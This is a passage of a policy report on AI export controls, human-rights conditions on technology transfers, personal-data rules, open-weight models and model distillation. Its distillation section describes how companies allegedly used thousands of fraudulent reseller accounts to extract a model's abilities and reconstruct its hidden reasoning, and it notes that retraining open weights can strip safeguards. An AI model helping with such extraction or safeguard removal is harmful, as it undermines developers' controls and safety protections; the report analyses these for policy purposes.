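| Designated packages may get faster licence reviews | BIS decides within a fixed number of days |
| No promise of continued access | The supplier gives 90 days' notice of a cut, except in a defined emergency |

The notice period would be the hardest to obtain because it would limit Washington's ability to act quickly, and an emergency exception could make most of the promise ineffective. A copy of the model weights would protect a partner better, but the supplier would then have to trust that partner's security.

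## Human rights, privacy and democratic values as conditions

None of those agreements includes terms on how a partner government treats its own people. Officials often mention democracy, privacy and human rights when discussing technology sharing. These values can stop a transfer only if a law requires an exporter or official to check for them, as a few laws do.

### The EU rule on surveillance exports

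In the early 2010s, security researchers began finding that governments were using European spyware against their critics. Human Rights Watch's *Looking the Other Way* (2026) describes the case of Ahmed Mansoor, an activist in the United Arab Emirates who is now serving a 15-year prison sentence. Researchers found in 2012 that the Emirati government had targeted him with software from two European companies, Gamma International and Hacking Team.

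The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added some surveillance tools to their common list in 2013, but new products kept appearing that matched no entry. Article 5 of the EU's Regulation 2021/821 therefore covers unlisted items "specially designed" for watching people covertly through data from computer or telephone systems. According to the Council of the European Union's *Guidelines on the export of cyber-surveillance items under Article 5* (2024), covert surveillance must have been the main purpose of the design, though the product can have other uses.

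An exporter of such an item can come under a licence requirement in two ways:

- The national authority tells the exporter that the item is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war.
- The exporter learns this from its own checks and notifies the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

Suppose a Belgian company wants to sell an interior ministry software that secretly maps who calls whom. Under the guidelines, the company should look for red flags, such as past misuse of a similar product or a buyer with ties to a repressive government. It must notify the Belgian authorities if it learns that the ministry wants the software to track down journalists. It probably need not do so if it knows only that the country has a poor reputation, because the guidelines define awareness as "positive knowledge" and exclude a merely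 theoretical risk.

This is a higher bar than in US export law, which also counts awareness of a high probability. Germany's export authority warns that wilful blindness may count as awareness. But Human Rights Watch points out that the rule relies on companies to report facts that could lose them a sale.

Article 5 covers only some of the AI used in surveillance. Facial recognition software that analyses stored video can qualify if its makers designed it mainly for covert surveillance. Cameras that film public spaces do not qualify, although a complete system of cameras and AI might. An AI chip or a general chatbot is not specially designed for surveillance, so a European company could sell either to a secret police force without triggering Article 5.

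### The record of refusals

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) and its 2026 successor give the number of decisions on surveillance items, both listed and unlisted. The last column divides refusals by all decisions:

| Year | Licences | Refusals | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 115 | 35 | 23% |
| 2022 | 224 | 37 | 14% |
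| 2023 | 330 | 20 | 6% |
| 2024 | 293 | 13 | 4% |

The refusal rate for surveillance exports fell by more than four-fifths in three years. The Commission changed how it collects the data starting with the 2022 figures, which may explain part of the fall. Exporters may also have learned which applications will fail and stopped submitting them. EU countries refused 487 applications for other dual-use items in 2024 and granted 18,549 individual licences, a refusal rate of about 2.6%. Surveillance exports are therefore still refused somewhat more often than other dual-use exports.

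It is harder to judge whether the authorities refused the right applications. Exporters applied to sell to 71 destinations in 2024, and 233 of the 320 applications were for equipment that intercepts telecommunications. But the Commission publishes item types and destinations separately and gives decisions only as an EU-wide total, so readers cannot tell whether an interception system went to Norway or to Azerbaijan.

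The Commission told Human Rights Watch that so few companies export these items that publishing more detail could identify them. Human Rights Watch says the regulation requires this information to be public, and asked all 27 EU governments for their records. Many answers were incomplete, but they showed exports from Bulgaria to Azerbaijan and from Poland to Rwanda. Both destinations have long records of repression.

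Those exports may well have been lawful. An older EU text, Common Position 2008/944, requires governments to refuse a licence when there is a "clear risk" of use for internal repression. Regulation 2021/821 requires them only to take that text into account, along with foreign policy and other factors, so an authority can recognise the risk and still approve the sale. The Commission is now evaluating the regulation. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reported in July that a public consultation was due to close on 15 October.

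### Human-rights review of American licences

The United States has long required licences to export police equipment such as fingerprint analysers, polygraphs and restraints. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 742.7 Crime control and detection* says the bureau will generally favour licence applications unless there is civil disorder in the country or a risk that the buyer will use the items to abuse human rights.

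In October 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Amendment to Licensing Policy for Items Controlled for Crime Control Reasons* (2020) extended this review to nearly every other item that needs a licence. Officials now apply it whenever a buyer could use the item "specifically to violate or abuse human rights". The American test can therefore cover AI chips, which Article 5 does not. The bureau's *Human Rights Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023) tells exporters to disclose any relevant facts and forbids them to "self-blind" by ignoring what they learn in the normal course of business.

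The human-rights review applies only to sales that already need a licence for another reason. When BIS began in November 2026 to require licences for chips going to Malaysia, it also gained the power to refuse those sales on human-rights grounds. It cannot do so when an American cloud company reports a shipment to its own Malaysian data centre instead of applying for a licence. The review therefore covers the countries that BIS considers likely to divert chips, which may not be the ones most likely to misuse them.

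BIS does not appear to publish how many chip licences it has refused for human-rights reasons, so there are no American figures to compare with the European ones. The policy survived the change of administration and was still in force in February 2026, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. Efforts to extend it have stalled. In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposed new controls on facial recognition systems and on sales to foreign police and security services. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg lists a proposed rule on crime-control items among those the Commerce Department withdrew in 2025, and that rule may have been part of the same plan.

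### Xinjiang and the Entity List

The Entity List is less targeted, because a listed company needs a licence even for items that others can buy without one. In October 2019 BIS listed 28 Chinese organisations over the surveillance and detention of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. They included local police bureaus, the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii. BIS made further listings over Xinjiang in March 2023 (Mayer Brown, 2023). At the same time it amended the regulations to make the protection of human rights an explicit reason for listing, as Gibson Dunn's *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct for Export Controls* (2023) explains.

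Listing cuts a company off from American goods but does not stop it from selling its own. A large home market and a supply of Chinese parts helped Hikvision increase its revenue from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024. The listing may have made its products worse or more expensive, but the company stayed in the surveillance business.

BIS had more success with Sandvine, a Canadian maker of network equipment. It added the company to the Entity List in February 2024 because Egypt had used Sandvine's technology to monitor and censor the web. By October, Sandvine had left 32 countries and was leaving another 24, and BIS removed it from the list. Sandvine depended on American suppliers and Western customers and knew what it had to do to be removed, whereas Hikvision's largest customers include the government whose conduct led to its listing.

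### The code of conduct

The United States tried to turn this practice into a common policy through the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative, launched at a Summit for Democracy in December 2021. The initiative produced a code of conduct in March 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden Administration and International Partners Release Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2023) names 24 governments that endorsed the code, including the United States, Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

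The *Code of Conduct for Enhancing Export Controls of Goods and Technology*, which the Australian foreign ministry (DFAT) reproduces on its website, is voluntary. Governments promise to "make efforts" to keep their controls up to date, to share information about risky technologies and to seek assurances from buyers. The code contains no list of items, no test for refusal and no procedure for dealing with a government that breaks its promise. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) was unsure whether the two-page document would change American licensing at all.

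Israel and Italy, the home countries of the spyware makers NSO Group and Hacking Team, were not among the code's first endorsers. Bulgaria was, and the exports to Azerbaijan that Human Rights Watch found came from there, though some may predate the code.

No government seems to have formally renounced the code, but there has been little public sign of activity under it since the Biden administration left office. The current administration has generally moved away from this kind of commitment. In January 2026 it announced that the United States would leave the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet. Strayer and Harb's *Dubious Delistings and the Misuse of Targeted Sanctions* counts more than 170 people and companies sanctioned over alleged human-rights abuse or corruption that the administration has removed from US sanctions lists or given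 licences. Sanctions are a separate system from export controls, so the count is evidence of the administration's priorities but not of how BIS decides on export licences.

### Personal data: an American and a European test

Privacy law can also stop a transfer, in this case of data. A US Justice Department rule in force since 8 April 2025 restricts sending Americans' sensitive data to six countries of concern: China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It also covers companies at least half owned from those countries and people who work for them. The rule applies once the data passes these thresholds within 12 months:

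| Type of data | More than |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other data on the body's molecules, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
| Personal finances | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

The thresholds apply even to anonymised or encrypted data, and the rule covers any amount of certain data about government staff and sites. An American clinic may not sell the genomes of 150 patients to a laboratory in Shanghai. It may let a Shanghai company process the billing records of 12,000 patients, but only if it follows federal security requirements that prevent the company from accessing the sensitive data. If the clinic sells those records to a German data broker, the contract must forbid resale to the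 countries of concern.

Khlaaf and colleagues objected in 2024 that the executive order behind this rule did not cover AI models, although an attacker can sometimes extract training data from a model by prompting it. The final rule partly addresses this objection. In one of its examples, a company may not license a chatbot to Chinese users if it knows, or should know, that the chatbot can reproduce bulk personal data from its training. The rule still does not seem to cover a model that has learned from such data but cannot reproduce it.

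The rule's purpose is national security, and Paul, Weiss' *2025 Year in Review* (2026) groups it with other new national security tools. The rule protects Americans from six governments, but it leaves American brokers free to sell the same records to one another and does not consider how a recipient country treats its own citizens' data.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the European Commission can issue an adequacy decision for a country whose data protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Before deciding, the Commission examines the country's rule of law, the limits on intelligence agencies' access to data, the independence of the data regulator and whether foreigners can go to court. Once the decision is issued, personal data can flow to that country as freely as within the EU. Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Kingdom all have adequacy decisions.

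Data can also go to other countries under standard contracts, but the exporter must check that local law allows the recipient to honour the contract. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because staff in China could view European data remotely and the company had not shown that this data had equivalent protection.

The EU test has also stopped transfers to an ally. In 2015 and again in 2020, the EU's highest court struck down the Commission's arrangements for sending data to the United States, largely because American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data and Europeans had too little redress. The United States responded by limiting that access and creating a review court, and the Commission approved a third arrangement in 2023. A lower EU court upheld it in September 2025.

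Adequacy would be a promising template for sharing chips and AI models. The criteria are public, a country can change its law to meet them, and a court can overrule officials who waive them for a friendly country. But the process is slow. The Commission has approved fewer than twenty countries in about 25 years, and the courts took years to strike down arrangements that companies were using every day.

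### A club of democracies

Around 2020, several proposals would have made democracy itself the condition for access. In *Foreign Affairs*, Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine called for a group of twelve "techno-democracies" to coordinate on export controls, standards and supply chains. The Center for a New American Security proposed an alliance of ten countries and the EU. In March 2021, Senator Mark Warner introduced the Democracy Technology Partnership Act, which would have created a $5 billion fund for joint projects, but Congress did not pass it.

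These proposals rest on a reasonable argument. Democracies have courts, a free press and elections, so they are more likely to discover and correct the misuse of a powerful technology. They are also less likely to go to war with one another, so they can depend on each other more safely.

Membership based on values may leave out countries whose factories matter. Cohen and Fontaine's twelve countries included Finland, Sweden, India and Israel but not the Netherlands, home of ASML, or Taiwan, home of TSMC. Cohen and Fontaine could have added both, since they are democracies, although Taiwan's diplomatic status makes any formal alliance awkward. Singapore and Malaysia are harder cases because both are important to the chip industry, but Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, calls them only partly free.

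In practice, governments have put security first. CoCom's members included Portugal while it was a dictatorship and Greece under its military junta, because both were useful against the Soviet Union. Pax Silica likewise includes Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which Freedom House rates as not free. According to Baker Botts, the 2025 US regulatory agenda includes a planned rule for sharing AI technology with "trusted" partners. The agenda gives high-tech surveillance as one reason for controlling chips, but a government trusted not to pass chips to China could still use them to watch its own people.

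Democracies can nonetheless act together without a charter. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, a coalition restricted exports to Russia. According to the European Commission, it has 39 members with substantially similar controls, including Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The EU-US Trade and Technology Council, set up in 2021 with a working group on export controls, had helped prepare for this cooperation. However, the members united in response to a war, and they have agreed less readily about China.

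Critics also suspect that appeals to values hide commercial interests. One test is whether acting on the value costs the exporter money. The Xinjiang listings did, since American companies lost customers, and so did the European rulings on data. A programme that promotes democratic AI by requiring 51% American ownership is much less convincing, because the requirement benefits its sponsor financially and excludes Canadian-owned companies even if their owners support democracy.

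Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests basing access on a country's conduct instead of its type of government. A country could import the best chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of advanced AI, so even China could qualify in principle. This would be fairer and would address dangerous models directly. However, certification would not replace a human-rights test, because a government could run a safe, well-inspected data centre and still use it for repression.

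### Chips for the Emirates

Consider 20,000 B300s for a state-backed company in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates have no competitive national elections, and their record with spyware includes the Mansoor case. Here is what each test would do:

| Test | Effect on the sale |
|---|---|
| EU Article 5 | None, even if the chips came from Europe, because they are not specially designed for surveillance |
| US human-rights review | BIS could refuse, since the sale needs a licence, but does not have to |
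| Entity List | None unless BIS lists the buyer |
| Code of conduct | BIS should consider the risk, with no penalty if it approves |
| US bulk data rule | None on the chips; limits on passing Americans' data to China |
| An adequacy test for technology | Probably fails, since the main Emirati data law exempts government bodies |
| Membership of a democratic alliance | Fails |

The two tests that would most clearly stop the sale do not exist for chips. Of the existing tests, only the licence review has any force, and it leaves the decision to officials. The US government approved similar sales in November 2025 on terms covering security, reporting and investment. The published terms do not limit surveillance of people in the United Arab Emirates.

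Supporters of such sales reply that dealing with these buyers helps secure safeguards. They argue that a refused buyer may turn to China, whose suppliers scrutinize customers less, whereas an approved buyer has a reason to keep its promises. Some evidence supports this. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in April 2024, G42 said it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies and was removing Huawei equipment. The American and Emirati governments backed the investment with a security agreement.

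But those concessions were about China, which is what Washington had asked about. They show that the Emirates will accept demanding conditions to get American technology, so Washington has less excuse for not asking for human rights conditions too. The threat to buy from China instead is also weak while Huawei is so short of chips. Washington could require the operator to refuse police and intelligence customers that lack a court's approval, and to show an outside auditor its list of tenants.

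Enforcement would be easier if an American company ran the data centre. In September 2025 Microsoft, acting under its own terms of service, cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. It did so only after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them to store and analyse Palestinians' phone calls, but it could act within weeks because it still controlled the computers.

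Engagement also fails to serve one purpose of the American controls, which under section 742.7 are meant to "distance the United States" from abuses as well as deter them. If an Emirati agency would have found the computing power elsewhere, selling it American chips may not make its victims worse off. But the United States would still have supplied the equipment, and a better-guarded data centre will not satisfy someone who objects to that.

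## Open research, open models and intellectual property

American export controls do not apply to knowledge that anyone can get. A company that needs a licence to email chip designs to one engineer in Shanghai could post them on a public website without one. Few companies would, because competitors could read the designs too. Commercial secrecy therefore keeps much technology out of foreign hands. An AI developer that releases its model for anyone to download takes it outside the controls.

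### What publication exempts

Under the EAR, unclassified technology or software counts as published when the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from a library, an open conference or a website. The regulations no longer apply to it once it is published, so even a company on the Entity List may receive it. This is why open-weight models need no licence, and why ECCN 4E091, the abandoned control on model weights, covered only closed models.

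A separate exemption covers fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and have not agreed to restrict. The policy dates from 1985, when President Reagan directed the government to classify such research if it had to stay secret, and otherwise to restrict it only where the law required.

Suppose a chip company pays a university laboratory to train a model. If the company may review the paper before publication to remove its own confidential data, the research is still exempt from export controls. If the company can veto the paper, or the laboratory keeps the weights and sells access to them, the exemption does not cover what they withhold. The exemption also does not cover equipment, so the laboratory would need a licence to send an H100 to a partner university in Beijing.

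Because of these exemptions, the regulations are strictest about limited sharing and do not cover unlimited sharing, even though only limited sharing can be monitored. In June 2026, a Commerce Department letter stopped Anthropic from showing two models to a Canadian employee. If Anthropic had already published the weights, the regulations would not have applied, and anyone, including the Chinese army, could have downloaded them.

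BIS wrote the exemptions into its own regulations, so it could narrow them. But the last time the US government seriously tried to control what programmers could publish, it backed down.

### The encryption dispute

In the early 1990s American companies could generally export encryption products only if the keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found such a key in three and a half hours using about 250 networked computers. Foreign customers who wanted stronger encryption could buy it elsewhere. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

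Stopping the spread of knowledge was even harder. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, an encryption program for ordinary computers, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. During the investigation, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which anyone overseas could buy and scan. The State Department likewise allowed Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* to be exported freely, but required a licence to export a floppy disk containing the code printed in it.

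Daniel Bernstein, another Berkeley student, sued for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeal panel ruled two to one in his favour. The majority reasoned that source code is a form of speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas, and that requiring a licence to publish it was censorship in advance. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In 2000 a different appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

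The weak products remained in use after the rules that led companies to make them had ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still make many websites fall back on the old export-grade keys.

Model weights, like encryption software, cannot be recalled once they are uploaded. But any competent programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, whereas few companies can train a leading model, so a government could monitor nearly all of them before release. The legal argument is also weaker for weights. The judges' reasoning about the exchange of ideas fits weights less well than source code because nobody can read a file of weights, though no court has decided the point.

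PGP also needed far less hardware, and could run on an ordinary home computer in the 1990s. Kimi K3 takes up 2,800 gigabytes, so just holding it in memory takes 20 H200 chips with 141 gigabytes each. Any army could get 20 chips, but chip controls can still limit how many people a rival serves with a downloaded model.

The lesson about foreign suppliers carries over best. An American ban on open weights would leave Chinese open-weight models on the market, just as the 40-bit limit left those 805 foreign products. Khlaaf and colleagues go further and call limits on releasing weights futile, because attackers can learn what they need by querying a closed model. That overstates what queries can do, since they can transfer only some of a model's abilities, slowly and at a cost, while a download provides all of them at once.

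### Giving models away

Supporters of open weights argue first that outsiders can check the models. A researcher who has the weights can look inside the model, repeat an experiment on the same version and publish the result without asking the developer. Users can also change behavior they dislike. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship.

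Openness also lets developers benefit from other people's work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 189 official open-weight releases with 1,792 versions adapted by outside developers. In every size class, the best adaptations repeatedly matched or beat the originals, most clearly among small models. Supporters also expect openness to attract talent, because students learn on models they can take apart and companies hire people who already know their tools.

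The main objection to releasing open models is that a developer cannot withdraw them. If it finds a dangerous ability in weights it has published, it can only warn people. The retraining that removed censorship from DeepSeek's R1 can also remove safeguards against helping with weapons or hacking. Rivals can also use open models for free. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them at an academy of the People's Liberation Army, described a military intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama model. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them.

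China's open-weight releases are the best available test of these arguments. Jin and colleagues looked at four American policy events between August 2022 and December 2024, three of them export controls. They counted "forks", the copies developers make of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub to work on them. Around these events, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 a week per project among developers the paper associates with China, and by 0.012 among those it associates with the United States. For an average project in the Chinese group, that is one extra fork every seven weeks.

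Jin and colleagues describe this as an association, and the evidence for it is weak. They could not see where developers lived, so they assigned each copy to a country by the hour of the day. If those hours are in Universal Time, as GitHub's public records are, the "Chinese" group includes copies made throughout the European working day and most of the American morning. DeepSeek also released its V3 model less than five weeks after the last of the four events, which would have attracted developers even without new export controls. Beijing was also promoting open-source software before the chip rules. The controls may have encouraged Chinese companies to open their models, but these figures are not enough to establish that.

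The evidence that people use the models is stronger. Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American scientists refer to Chinese open models at broadly similar rates, but American patents hardly mention them. Jin and colleagues suspect that company lawyers prefer not to disclose Chinese models, though part of the explanation is probably that patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months.

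A report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy, often without anyone tracking them. It attributed their wide use to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best models, and said the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at that price. The committee compared the situation to that of Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap. Removing that equipment took years and billions of dollars.

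The comparison is only partly right. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers does not depend on the Chinese developer for maintenance, and replacing a model is usually much easier than replacing a network of radio masts. The committee is more convincing about hidden behaviour when it warns that Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. An outsider who has the weights may still not find the problem.

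Chinese companies thus won American users by giving up control of their models, as supporters of openness would predict. The objection that open models help rivals also holds. American companies build products on Chinese models for free, and Chinese developers have made extensive use of American models.

### Foreign researchers

Foreigners can also work more freely in American laboratories when the research is open. A Chinese doctoral student in California can work on a language model without a licence if her laboratory intends to publish the results. She can run her experiments on H100s, because using a chip does not reveal how to design or build one. If she then joins a company that makes etching machines, the company may need a deemed export licence before showing her its controlled technical files.

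The rule depends on her most recent citizenship or permanent residence. If she had become a Canadian citizen, the law would treat the disclosure as an export to Canada, and if she held an American green card, no licence would be needed. An employer that sponsors her for a skilled-worker visa must state on the form whether her work will require an export licence.

AI companies had mostly avoided this problem until the June 2026 letter, which applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers for two weeks. The fundamental research exemption could not apply to them because Anthropic does not intend to publish its model weights.

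A lasting rule of that kind would harm American AI research. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, 38% of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had done so in the United States. A licence requirement does give the government a chance to check employees first, and some employees do steal secrets. But a researcher who goes home because the paperwork takes too long can legally take her skills to a Chinese laboratory.

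### Learning from a closed model

Even when a developer keeps a model's weights secret, competitors can learn from the answers the model gives customers. In the original form of this technique, called distillation, a small "student" model learned to match a large "teacher" model's probabilities for every possible next word. Commercial services rarely reveal these probabilities in full. Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that developers now also train the student on pairs of prompts and answers, or have the teacher grade the student's attempts.

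The practice is common. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". The dispute with China is about scale and about how the companies got access. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models:

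| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, marking answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | using software tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by AI agents, using software tools |

Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. An average of about 700 exchanges per account would not stand out, but Anthropic says it noticed thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at the same few abilities, from accounts that shared payment methods and timing. Some prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, which is good material for training a model to reason.

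The Chinese government rejects the charge that the country's AI companies rely on stolen technology. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this charge, and outsiders cannot check the attribution without the company's logs. But Anthropic gives specific details, saying that technical data from the Moonshot accounts matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

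It is much harder to say what the companies gained. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would yield 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. But answers from a stronger model are most useful late in training, when developers need far less data. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples for one late stage of R1's training, so Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges could have mattered a great deal.

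Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek, the company with by far the fewest exchanges, makes some of China's best models, which suggests that distilling Claude was not decisive. DeepSeek may also have distilled other models. According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI told Congress the same month that it had evidence that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models and those of other American laboratories.

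The accusations have since grown. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Alibaba ran 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts in six weeks. That averages about 27 a day per account, fewer than a busy programmer might make. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3, but did not say how the government knew. Moonshot did not answer the reporter's request for comment.

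The dates limit what that last accusation can mean. Because of the June shutdown, Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than four weeks when Kratsios spoke, and Kimi K3 was already out. Moonshot might have used Fable 5's answers to refine a nearly finished model, but it could hardly have used them to build a model with 2.8 trillion weights in that time.

### Why property law fits badly

Trade secret law works well against an employee who copies files. In 2024 federal prosecutors used it to charge Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with taking hundreds of confidential documents about the company's AI systems. It is difficult to say what property a distiller has stolen, because a distiller takes no files and never sees the model's weights or code.

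American copyright law requires a human author, so generally nobody owns the copyright in a model's answers. Leading developers' terms also assign any rights in an answer to the customer. Patents protect publicly disclosed inventions, such as a training method, but a competitor can learn from a model's answers without using that method. Sokhansanj notes that the American laboratories have not alleged patent infringement.

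To have a trade secret, a company must take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, but a developer shows its model's answers to anyone with an account. Federal law also expressly provides that reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it) is not an improper way to learn a secret. The best counterargument relies on the false accounts. In *Compulife v. Newman*, an appeals court allowed a trade secret claim over mass copying of insurance quotes that were individually available to the public, but that case involved a proprietary database and allegedly copied code.

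A legal claim against distillers may depend largely on whether they obtained the model's hidden reasoning, which the developer does not show to customers. Sokhansanj thinks obtaining it would strengthen a claim, but sees no evidence that distillers have done so. Anthropic says only that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct the reasoning. A model's reconstruction of its reasoning may differ from the original, so even a successful attempt would leave room for dispute in court.

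Distillers most clearly break the developer's terms of service, which forbid customers from using its models' answers to train competing models. But the terms bind only those who agree to them, often resellers using false names, and a US court judgment is hard to collect in China. In practice, the developer closes the reseller's account, and the reseller then opens a new one.

The distillers may be most legally vulnerable over their use of false names. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer system without authorisation. The Supreme Court read the statute narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), and breaking a website's terms is generally not enough to violate it. But a company that returns under a false identity after the developer has blocked it is arguably bypassing a barrier. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeal court upheld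 convictions for accessing a public website with other people's credentials.

### The White House and Congress

On 23 April 2026 Kratsios signed NSTM-4, a memorandum accusing foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. It named no companies. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the government promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate, work out best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

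The memorandum promises to explore measures but does not impose any. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that wants stronger action, criticized it for not specifying which legal powers the government would use and for overlooking chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Distillers need chips to train on the answers they collect. The November 2026 rule on remote access has since addressed part of the complaint about chips.

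Antitrust law discourages competitors from sharing information about their customers. If Anthropic closes a reseller's accounts and cannot tell OpenAI how it recognised them, the reseller can move to OpenAI. In 2014 the government issued guidance that companies could share information about cyberattacks, and Congress later wrote that protection into law. Just Security recommends doing the same for distillation. The authorities have become more open about the threat. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency described the tactics as "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

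The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) is a more forceful proposal. It would give officials 180 days to identify who has carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models and who has sold the false accounts used in them. The government would publish a list of attackers and vote on adding them to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their assets but would not have to, which leaves room to bargain with a company that agrees to stop.

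The version of the bill introduced in April defines an attack broadly enough to include training a model on another model's answers in breach of terms that specifically forbid it, even without false accounts. American developers would therefore decide what counts as an attack when they write their terms. The list could include any foreign company that conducts an attack, wherever it has its headquarters, but not an American company that did the same, so a French start-up that trained on Claude's answers could in principle appear beside MiniMax.

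The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to none on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that carrying it out would cost $35 million through 2031. Progress then slowed. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging the government to pass the bill on 15 November, and it was not among the three export control bills reported to be in the December defence package. In October, Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, described a milder bipartisan bill that would have a federal standards agency write guidance for developers.

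### Theft or competition

Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), argues that distillation is not theft and that calling it theft will produce bad law. The wrong lies in creating false accounts and evading bans, which the government can pursue without making a model's answers property. Property rights in answers would let a few large developers stop everyone else, including small American companies that build open models, from learning from their models. Developers have themselves learned from open-source software, published research and the writing of millions of people.

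IAPS replies, in effect, that the harm is the same whatever the law calls it. American companies spend billions of dollars on research, and a competitor that obtains much of the result through fake accounts can undercut them. If enough competitors do so, investors may fund less research. IAPS therefore wants Congress to declare that the listed attackers have engaged in significant trade secret theft. This would help open the way to sanctions under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 without waiting for a court to agree that the attacks are trade secret theft.

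Economic harm alone does not show that the law should forbid distillation. The law permits many kinds of free riding, such as selling generic medicines after a patent expires, because competition benefits customers. It forbids free riding that would destroy the reason to invest, but nobody has measured whether distillation comes close to doing that. Sokhansanj wants CAISI to study how much distillation adds to a model's abilities and whether the safeguards survive. Until there is an answer, the narrower approach looks better, since developers could act against most of the conduct that Anthropic describes without any new property right.

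On 1 September 2026, the US Justice Department told a court that OpenAI may train on newspapers' copyrighted articles without permission. Eight days later, US intelligence agencies warned about Chinese companies training on American models' answers. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) argues that these positions are inconsistent. They are consistent if Washington's complaint is about fraud, because reading a public web page is different from opening 24,000 accounts under false names. But if Washington claims that the answers themselves are property, the newspapers have at least as good a claim to their articles.

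### Where the aims conflict

Most measures that protect a developer's property cost something in openness, and they do not always help the United States keep its lead:

| Measure | Property | Openness | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a model's reasoning | Distillers have less to copy | Outsiders cannot check how the model reached its answer | Slows rivals that distil |
| Verify every customer | False accounts become harder to open | Some legitimate foreign users stay away | Slows distillation, but may send customers to Chinese models |
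| Create rights in a model's answers | Developers can sue distillers | Small developers lose a cheap way to train open models | Publishers may demand similar rights from American developers |
| Release strong American weights | The developer gives up its secret | Anyone can study and adapt the model | Wins users from Chinese models, but rivals get the model too |

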